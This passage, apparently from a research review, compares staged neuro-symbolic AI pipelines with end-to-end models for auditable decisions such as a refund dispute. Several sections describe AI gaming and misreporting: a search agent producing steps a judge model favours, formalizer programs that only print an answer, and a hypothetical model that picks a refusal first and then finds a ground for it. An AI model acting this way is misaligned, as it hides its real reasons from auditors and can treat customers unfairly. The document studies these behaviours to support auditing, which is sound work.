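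One reply to the objection is that models seldom notice edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the reasoning they showed to four open models and asked the models to identify the edited half. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and no better than guessing when the prompt did not warn the models about possible edits. The study could not include the leading commercial models because their providers do not let outsiders insert reasoning.

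This reply is only partly convincing, because a model can give edited text less weight without reporting the edit, as seems to have happened with the handwritten sentences about blackmail. Asking the model directly is also a flawed test, since *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they have detected tampering. Napa and colleagues reduced that problem by leaving half of the reasoning unedited, so a model that always said yes would have scored only 50%.

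How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the audit. To learn what produced the original refusal, an auditor should prefer a record the system could have written itself, which they could get by running the assumption stage several times and using a run that produced a later delivery date. To learn whether staff can correct the system, the auditor should type in the new date by hand, as an employee would. If the carrier confirms delivery on 2 March and the model still refuses the refund after an employee enters that date, the correction has failed, even if the model ignored the date only because the entry looked unusual.

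## What happens to the steps when stages are trained together

Editing a record can show that the answer depends on a field, but it can't show that the field's label is accurate. Suppose the shop trains two neural networks together on past refund decisions. One estimates the receipt date from the case file, and the other uses that date to decide whether to pay. Staff had also refused refunds for worn goods, but the file contains only photographs of the goods and no entry for wear. Training adjusts the date network to improve the final decision, so it may learn to output an early date when the goods look worn. For a worn kettle that arrived on 2 March, the trace would then show "received 27 February". A reviewer who changed the date would see the decision change, but would still attribute the refusal to the date instead of the wear.

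*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, distinguishes two ways to train a system with several parts: *outcome supervision*, which adjusts every part according to the final result, and *process supervision*, which judges each step by whether it does its own job well. It gives the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. MuZero has a network that turns observations into an internal state, a "dynamics" network that predicts the next state after a move, and a network that evaluates states and suggests moves. Although the dynamics network looks like a model of the game, the internal states need not match anything a person would recognise as a board position, because training tunes all three networks together to win and to be consistent with one another.

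Ought expects the same pressure in most systems, because developers can almost always improve a single measure by tuning all the parts together. Doing so "messes with the meaning of the components". Ought bases this argument on what joint training allows, and did not measure what MuZero's networks had learned. Other researchers have measured this in smaller systems.

### Modules that do each other's work

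A *neural module network* turns a question into a short program whose steps are small neural networks with names such as "find" and "filter". In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested whether these modules did what their names suggest. In one task, the system had to judge whether a sentence about two photographs was true. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. The researchers supplied correct programs, so a wrong intermediate result had to come from a module. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects each module should have selected.

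The most accurate version learned only from the final true-or-false answers. It was right 71.2% of the time, almost as often as a comparable network without modules (71.7%). Yet its modules' selections scored only 0.11 against the annotators' boxes, where the best achievable score was 0.89. In one case the system correctly answered that not all the dogs were black, although the "find" module had missed one because it was already doing some of the filtering.

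The counting module was partly responsible. It could use the visual features of the objects, so it could arrive at the right number from a poor selection. Subramanian and colleagues tried simpler counters and other changes:

| Version | Right answers (%) | Match with annotators' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Counter with access to visual features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up the selection scores | 68.4 | 0.28 |
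| Small counter without visual features | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Small counter, with "find" and "filter" first trained on labelled boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| As above, with each module seeing only its own words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The last change matters because language networks mix information from neighbouring words into each word's representation. In "red car", the representation of "car" may already include "red", so "find" could return only red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove.

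Together, the changes quadrupled the match to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. That is a good trade, but 0.47 is still far from 0.89. Some of the shortfall comes from ordinary misrecognition. For example, "find" scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins. The measure compares each output with what a person would expect, so in the terms used here it measures whether the steps are correct, although Subramanian and colleagues call it faithfulness.

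There was a similar trade-off on questions about written passages. Adding a module that could skip the program and extract an answer directly raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules' outputs worse. It is less clear whether better module outputs help with unfamiliar questions. On the photographs, the version with the worst module outputs tended to do best on new kinds of programs. On the passages, however, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when training covered "maximum" and "greater than" but the test required "minimum" and "less than".

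### Concept scores that carry extra information

A *concept bottleneck model* passes its decision through values with human names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) includes one that looks at a knee X-ray, scores features such as bone spurs, and predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. Developers can train the two stages in three ways:

- In *independent* training, the concept detector learns from X-rays with labelled concepts, and the predictor learns from the true concept labels.
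- In *sequential* training, the detector learns in the same way, and the predictor then learns from the detector's scores while the detector stays frozen.
- In *joint* training, both learn together by minimizing *L*(answer) + λ*L*(concepts), where each *L* measures error and λ sets the weight on getting the concepts right.

If λ is zero, nothing in training ties the concept scores to their names. Even when λ is positive, a score can contain information about the answer that the true concept does not. Researchers call this *leakage*.

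Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by giving X-ray models only one concept at a time. Predicting severity from the true value of a single concept gave an average error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained model had an error of 0.44 to 0.50. Even perfect detection of the concept could not have achieved that, so the model's concept score must have included other information about the knee. Independent training gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those from the true concepts.

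Training the detector first does not fully solve the problem if it outputs probabilities. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze the detectors and trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Both concepts were always false, so the predictor's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A detector's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance varies between digits.

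Their second experiment shows how much information a score can carry under joint training. The model had to say whether at least two of three independent random numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, they settle the answer. Otherwise, it depends on the third. Suppose a perfect predictor that knows only the two signs compares a random positive case with a random negative one. A quarter of the time, the two known signs differ in both cases, and it must guess. It can therefore rank the positive case higher with probability at most 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried the sign of the third number.

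Exchanging parts between models can reveal this kind of private code, which accuracy alone cannot. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several models separately and paired the detector from one with the predictor from another. If both use the concepts as labelled, the exchange should do little harm to performance. The table gives results in percent for joint training on images of coloured shapes, with five possible answers.

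| Weight on concepts (λ) | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with another model's detector | Concepts detected correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

When the concept labels had a low weight in training, a predictor did no better than guessing when it received another model's concepts. The detection rate was also worse than it looks, because four of the ten concepts apply to every image, so a detector that marked every concept absent would be right 60% of the time. The problem disappeared at λ = 1. On photographs of 200 bird species, with the same weight, using another model's concepts reduced performance by only about half a point. Joint training therefore doesn't always corrupt the steps, but it does when the labels have too little influence.

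A low leakage score is not enough for an auditor either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives one model a score of almost zero because the model predicts the answer directly from the image, bypassing its concepts.

### Right sums from wrong digits

A symbol can also carry no extra information and still mean the wrong thing. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a case where a system gives accurate answers that obey its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols. The driving system that treats pedestrians as red lights is one example.

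Their digit example shows how training can fail to rule this out. A network reads two handwritten digits separately, and a program adds the readings. The training data gives the correct sum but not the digits, and it contains only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The table compares the correct reading with a wrong one that also fits both examples.

| | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | Image of 5 | 4 + 5 | 3 + 2 | New case: 2 + 4 |
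|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Both readings have zero training error, so training doesn't favor the correct one. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit the examples. Adding 2 + 4 = 6 to the training data would leave six readings. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 as well would leave only the correct one, because it fixes the reading of 2, which determines the readings of the other digits.

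More examples therefore help with addition. Marconato and colleagues report that no shortcut remains if training covers all pairs of digits and the same network reads both images. For some other rules, no amount of data is enough. If the program returns 0 when two binary digits are equal and 1 when they differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will always produce the right answer. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and treats finding them as a constraint problem, so a developer could use a solver before training to check whether the rules and examples allow a wrong reading of the inputs.

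Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if users only need accurate answers that obey the rules. But they matter to an auditor, who reads the symbols as an explanation.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to supervise the intermediate outputs with labels. This can take little work when there are few symbols. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes giving the network one labelled image per digit as an example of what each symbol should look like. It takes much more work when experts have to label many concepts in thousands of images. A pretrained model can supply the labels instead, but Marra and colleagues warn that the new system may then inherit that model's errors. Labels can also fail when two things always occur together. If every wing in the training photographs appears against blue sky, a wing detector may learn to recognise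 the sky instead of the wing.

Freezing the concept detector prevents training on the final task from changing it. With a full list of concepts, this seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model with a frozen detector identified 73.75% of birds using 112 concepts. The paper calls this procedure "zero-leakage", which is too strong, because the detectors for 4 and 5 also leaked under sequential training.

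Independent training loses much more accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a test that kept only 22 bird concepts. Independent training gave 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%. The larger model detected the named concepts about as well, and its predictions improved when a person corrected those concepts, because training had included cases with the true concept values filled in. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign and often necessary, since an incomplete list cannot fully explain a prediction whether or not the model leaks.

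That is a reasonable case for using such a model, but it does not help an auditor much. The independently trained model is less accurate, but its decisions follow from the 22 concepts in the record. The extra 26 points of accuracy depend on values that nobody has named. It would be better to add the missing concepts where possible, and otherwise record that the decision used unnamed inputs.

A narrow interface, such as one that replaces a probability with yes or no, limits what one stage can pass to the next. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that independent training with yes-or-no concepts rules out leakage by definition. Yes-or-no values protect less well without independent training. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts could capture a surprising amount about the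 data, and eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. Rounding also hides doubt, because the next stage receives the same "yes" for a probability of 0.51 as for 0.99.

Another option is to train one detector with several predictors, which makes it harder for the detector to develop a private code with any one of them. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used this method in the coloured-shapes test with λ = 0.1 and raised accuracy after an exchange from 26.1% to 48.6%. Raising λ to 1 worked far better, so using several predictors looks most useful when labels are scarce or unreliable.

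### Language-model pipelines

Rewarding each step works with language models too. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to mark the objects it mentions in an image as it reasons, rewarding both the final answer and the correct placement of the marks. On spatial questions, the resulting models matched, and sometimes beat, a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. So process supervision need not reduce accuracy, at least when the correct marks are known. An auditor would still need to intervene, for example by moving a mark, to test whether the answer depends on it. Where another model has to judge the steps, training can also teach the system to produce whatever steps that model scores highly, as happened with the search agent VERITAS.

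The older findings apply only partly, because they come mostly from small networks that learned their intermediate values from scratch. A language model starts with words whose meanings it has learned from human text, and many pipelines never train their stages together. A fixed solver or a BM25 search cannot drift. Leakage through the decimals of a probability also matters less when the stages exchange text, but a single paragraph can carry far more information than eight yes-or-no values.

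Reasoning shortcuts probably carry over most directly. Suppose a developer trains the model that writes formulas for the refund solver, and rewards it whenever the solver's result matches a past decision. The model could learn to guess the decision from the file and write a receipt date that produces it. The share of correct decisions would still be high, so the developer would have to compare the dates with carriers' records to catch this.

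Ought describes a compromise in which most stages learn from human demonstrations, but the search stage learns which queries lead to highly rated answers. Search seems a sensible place to allow this because the reviewer can still read the retrieved passages even if training makes the queries strange. A strange premise, however, would be used directly in the derivation.

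## Accuracy, coverage and cost compared with end-to-end generation

Each additional stage can introduce errors. If a system has five stages, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of cases. If a check after each stage catches and fixes half of the errors, each stage is right 97.5% of the time and all five are right in 0.975⁵, or 88%, of cases.

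In practice, errors in different stages are often correlated. A badly worded policy can cause errors in both the stage that retrieves it and the stage that translates it. Depending on how the errors overlap, the share of cases with no error could be anywhere from 75% (no two stages ever fail on the same case) to 95% (all five always fail together). More overlap leaves more cases free of errors, but it also weakens the checks, because a checker that misreads a sentence the same way the translator did will approve the mistake.

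Checks can also help far more than this arithmetic suggests. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, running on a laptop, 120 puzzles about ordering three, five or seven items. The model translated each puzzle into constraints such as before(A, B) and quoted the words that supported each one, and a program searched for an order that fitted. With only the syntax tidied up, 27.5% of the answers were right, compared with 31.7% when the model answered directly. They then added software that compared each constraint with the quoted words and corrected common errors, such as two items in the wrong order. Accuracy rose to 93.3% without another call to the model.

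The software made 3.2 repairs per puzzle on average, so the model was probably repeating a few mistakes that fixed rules can correct. The gain over direct answering is less certain because Ramírez and Alvarez allowed up to 1,280 tokens for a translation but limited direct answers to 128, even when they told the model to reason step by step.

### Current reasoning models

Reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer, are a harder test for staging. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested four of them, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and two older kinds of model. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning trips, arranging visits to friends across a city, and solving logic-grid puzzles. Each model either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer, with up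 to five rewrites if the program crashed or found no solution.

Direct answering was more accurate in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, according to the paper's abstract, though the breakdown in the body adds up to 16. In 10 of 12 combinations, the programs were less than half as accurate on the 20% of problems with the most constraints as on the 20% with the fewest. Most of the semantic errors the researchers examined were misstated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. A program with that mistake runs normally but returns a wrong schedule, so no error message prompts a rewrite.

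Similarly, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy when Kim and colleagues split translation and proof into two stages. Wang and colleagues also found that the solver was more cautious and less accurate on contracts than a model reasoning over the same formulas.

### Solving before translating

A follow-up study by Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, collected 2,000 attempts by three open reasoning models to write programs for similar problems. Although instructed to leave the solving to the program, the models did some of it in their written reasoning in 85% of attempts, and this work took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In the refund case, a model doing this would count the 32 days itself before writing a program to count them.

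Most programs then computed the answer again, which was redundant but harmless. About 9% took at least part of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 of the 1,791 programs that ran only printed an answer. A refund program of that kind would print "no refund" without doing any date arithmetic. If the answer is right, an accuracy test cannot distinguish such a program from one that computes the answer.

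The study also shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly. In 84 cases, the reasoning reached a wrong answer and the program computed its own answer without copying. Only 32% of these programs were right, and 37 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning, presumably because the model had based both on the same misreading of the problem.

Warnings in the prompt reduced the solving by only about a quarter. When the researchers replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder, and gave the program the real values only when it ran, the tokens spent on solving fell by 97% with no detectable loss of accuracy. They tested this with only two models on two scheduling tasks, and one of the models wrote 54% more reasoning per problem.

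Placeholders seem useful for an audit even where cost doesn't matter. If the model that translates the returns policy receives only RECEIPT_DATE and RETURN_DATE rather than the actual dates, it cannot adjust the formula to produce a particular answer for this customer. The stage that supplies the receipt date would still need a separate check.

### Where solvers helped an older model

An earlier paper, *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025), shows more clearly which problems suit a solver. He and Wang tested GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering unless prompted. The table gives the percentage of right answers when GPT-4o reasoned freely and when it wrote a program. The program figures are for the better of the versions they tried.

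| Task | Free reasoning | Program |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 87.7 |
| The same problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| Combining science facts (EntailmentBank) | 81.8 | 27.4 |
| Logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 28.2 | 71.7 |

The programs did better when the rules were given in the problem and the difficulty lay in calculation or search. In a logic-grid puzzle, for example, the solver might have to match owners, pets and drinks to houses. With *H* houses and *F* features there are (*H*!)^*F* arrangements (He and Wang give *H*! × *F*, which is far too small), so three houses with three features have 216 arrangements, and four with four have 331,776. From the smaller size to the larger, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's free reasoning fell from 62.5% to 10%, while that of GPT-4o's programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, fell from 90% to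 72.5%.

The programs did worse than end-to-end generation where the text left rules unstated. The EntailmentBank questions depend on everyday knowledge about how the science facts connect, and a program that lacks one of those connections cannot reach the conclusion. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) found a smaller gap on general-knowledge questions with an old Llama 2 model and traced it to translation.

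The advantage on grid puzzles depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o wrote its best programs when the prompt included a worked example that turned each sentence of a puzzle into one line of code. Without the example, its programs solved only 38.1% of the puzzles. Newer models have also removed much of the advantage. In the 2025 study by Amonkar and colleagues, programs for these puzzles usually did no better than direct answers. The weakness on unstated rules will probably last longer, because a better solver cannot supply a premise that nobody has written down.

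### The size of the translating model

A staged system also needs a model good enough to write the formulas. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model identifies the type of problem, picks one of four solvers and translates the problem into that solver's language. The table gives accuracy in percent on a mixture of logic problems and questions about matching patients to clinical trials. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on translations written by GPT-4o.

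| Model | Best result without a solver | With solvers | With solvers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 92.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.2 | 73.4 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 56.0 | 26.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.8 | 12.6 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 8.0 | 41.0 |

GPT-4o chose the correct solver 98% of the time and Qwen-2.5-7B 97.7%, but invalid translations caused 60% to 80% of the small models' errors. Even after fine-tuning, only the model specialized for code did better with solvers than without.

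DeepSeek-V3.1's results warrant some caution. Its direct answers to one set of true-or-false questions were right less than 8% of the time. That is much worse than guessing, so many answers probably failed because of their format.

Qwen3-4B is smaller than any of these models, yet it did well in Ramírez and Alvarez's tests, where it had to produce only a few kinds of constraint and the software repaired its usual mistakes. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, another small model, did poorly even in those tests once the puzzles included rules about whole groups of items. A shop that wants to run a small model on its own computers would do best to keep the formal language as small as its policy allows.

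### Coverage and the price of a wrong answer

Staged systems often decline to answer, so accuracy alone can be misleading. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results by Jurayj and colleagues on 100 tax calculations from SARA, the dataset that VeriCoT also used. A model either calculated the tax directly or translated the case into Prolog, and the system gave no answer if the program failed its checks. In one version of the Prolog approach, the model also translated the law, and in another, people wrote the Prolog rules.

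| Model | Direct: right / wrong | Model translates the law: right / wrong / no answer | Hand-written law: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 50 / 2 / 48 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 68 / 7 / 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 19 / 2 / 79 |

For o3, having the model translate everything gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. For GPT-5, using the hand-written law gave 22 fewer wrong answers but left 48 cases for someone else to decide, so the choice depends on how much a mistake costs. If a wrong answer costs *w* and an unanswered case costs *a*, the staged system is cheaper when 22*w* > 48*a*, that is, when a mistake costs more than about 2.2 times as much as handing over a case. Tax errors can easily exceed that ratio, though a wrongly refused refund on a cheap kettle might not.

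Kordjamshidi and colleagues also suspect that the SARA cases were in language models' training data. They made new versions by changing the numbers in the rules and the cases, and conclude that systems with solvers handle such changes better. That is plausible, but they computed the correct answers by running the same hand-written Prolog rules that the staged system uses, so any mistake in those rules would count in that system's favour.

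Some gaps in coverage are not caused by translation errors. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) reports that even after better training had reduced translation errors, some problems remained unsolved because the solver's fixed library lacked a theorem they needed. Other systems, such as FOL-Proof and VeriCoT, leave many cases uncertified because they are designed to be cautious.

### Delay and computing cost

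How staging compares in time and tokens depends on the method it replaces. In Ramírez and Alvarez's tests on the laptop, a direct answer took 3.6 seconds and 259 tokens on average, while the staged system took 11.3 seconds and 703 tokens. A vote among five sampled answers took 16.5 seconds and 619 tokens, and was right only 28.3% of the time. The search needed little computation because seven items have only 5,040 possible orders. Most of the extra time and tokens went into writing the constraints.

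With reasoning models, a staged system may cost less than a direct answer, though it may also be less accurate. Amonkar and colleagues found in 2025 that these models usually wrote fewer reasoning tokens when producing a program than when solving the problem directly.

The gap in computing resources is widest for planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and when they found a plan, they typically did so within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips.

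A search that takes little compute can still fail to finish. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) describes a test on 96 planning problems in which GPT-5.2 solved them all, taking about 102 seconds each. Two planners with a limit of 300 seconds solved between 15% and 65%, depending on the planner and the type of problem. The researchers deliberately chose problems that are hard for planners, so the result gives little evidence about ordinary ones.

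*REASON* (2026) argues that small systems with symbolic parts can match much larger language models while using less computation. One of its main examples is AlphaGeometry, which was built for geometry. That efficiency may not carry over to a returns desk, where the rules are simple and the hard part is understanding customers' emails.

### Building and maintaining the rules

People also have to write the formal rules and keep them up to date. The hand-written rules in the tax tests cover nine sections of the US tax code. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports that the dataset's creators edited these sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, then translated every statute and case into Prolog by hand. A tax office could not edit the law to suit its software. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) criticizes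 existing rule systems because people have to enter every rule and experts have to maintain them.

Language models can now draft many of these rules. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) turns a company's guidance on non-disclosure agreements into logical rules, each with questions that a language model answers from the contract. Malik and colleagues argue that written-out rules are easier to inspect, update and test than a long prompt. If the shop shortened its refund window to 14 days, it could change one number, rerun last year's cases and list every decision that would differ.

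An end-to-end system is easier to update in one respect, because the shop only has to replace the policy text. The shop could also rerun last year's cases, but some answers might change because of random sampling or because the model interprets an unrelated sentence differently. There are few published figures on how many hours of maintenance either approach takes. This is a serious gap, since maintenance could easily cost a small organization more than computing.

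### What a single model does better

The case for end-to-end generation is strongest when people cannot write down all the rules they use. An experienced shop assistant can tell whether a scratched kettle counts as "unused" but might struggle to define the term. A language model has learned from many examples of such judgments and can make similar ones without a definition. A staged system has to state the judgment as a named premise, which is useful for audit but may lose details that mattered.

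Some rules are also vague on purpose. *interwhen* (2026), which generates programs to check whether a model follows a policy, gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples that are hard to check. A developer could define the first as "within 24 hours", but that would be a new policy. When trained annotators disagree about what a contract implies, as Wang and colleagues' annotators sometimes did, a formula has to encode either one reading or both.

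General models have also improved quickly. On 360 planning problems, Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of the three planners solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231, so it was not relying mainly on familiar words. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), o3 solved 3.0% of a set of logic puzzles in one attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, solved 27.3%.

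The averages hide large differences between tasks. In one planning domain, about making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 31. In another, about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Staged systems also benefit from better models, which they can use as translators. But a developer who built one to compensate for GPT-4o's weakness at grid puzzles must now maintain a solver, a formal language and a set of repair rules, and may no longer need them for accuracy.

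Kong and colleagues reply that high average accuracy does not establish that any particular answer is right. Their most striking example is a neural sudoku solver that was right 98.3% of the time on puzzles like those in its training, but only 3.2% of the time when the puzzles had fewer digits filled in. The solver was a small specialized network, and a large language model may not fail as abruptly. Still, average accuracy is of little use to a customer who wants to know whether their own refusal was correct.

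### Answers with certificates

A designer can also let a model work by any method, as long as it delivers its answer with a *certificate*, extra output that a simple program can check to confirm that the answer is right. A plan can serve as a certificate. Corrêa and colleagues let language models find plans by any method, then ran every plan through a validator that applies the actions one by one and checks that the goal holds at the end. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which people could accept without trusting the model's reasoning.

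Kong and colleagues recommend symbolic checks where people can state the constraints exactly, checking is much easier than solving, and mistakes have serious consequences. A failed check gives the system a clear reason to try again or hand the case to a person, so the main drawback of requiring certainty is lower coverage.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that for some constant *c* greater than 1, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in fewer than about *c*ⁿ steps. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three statements has the right truth value, and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same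 month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

The Lean proof shows an auditor that the result holds, however the model found it. A person still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it defines 3-SAT and running time in the usual way, and check the proof for extra axioms, which GPT-5's proofs sometimes added in Kim and colleagues' tests. Both checks take far less work than following the whole proof.

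The certificate omits how the model found the algorithm, including which ideas it tried first and where they came from. It may also do little to explain why the algorithm works. Fortnow notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. These omissions matter to historians and to anyone who wants to build on the idea, but they do not affect whether the hypothesis is false.

### Certificates for contested facts

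Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms and definitions, so a checked proof settles the question. In the refund case, the dispute is over a premise. A solver can validly certify a refusal based on A1 and a refund based on arrival on 2 March. Consistent axioms can't prove both a theorem and its negation, but a model that can choose its own premises can often support either answer.

How the system reaches a decision also matters more here than in mathematics. Suppose a model decides to refuse the refund because the customer has complained before, then looks for a valid ground and finds that the goods came back after 32 days. Its certificate would pass every check. If the rule and dates are right, the shop owes no refund, but it may still have treated the customer unfairly, especially if it usually overlooks a two-day delay. Only a record of how the system reached its decision, or a comparison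 with similar customers, could reveal the unfairness.

The surrounding software can limit the first problem by fixing the premises before the model starts, so the model supplies only the derivation. When a fact is missing, such as the delivery date here, the software can instead require the model to look for a certificate for each possible answer.
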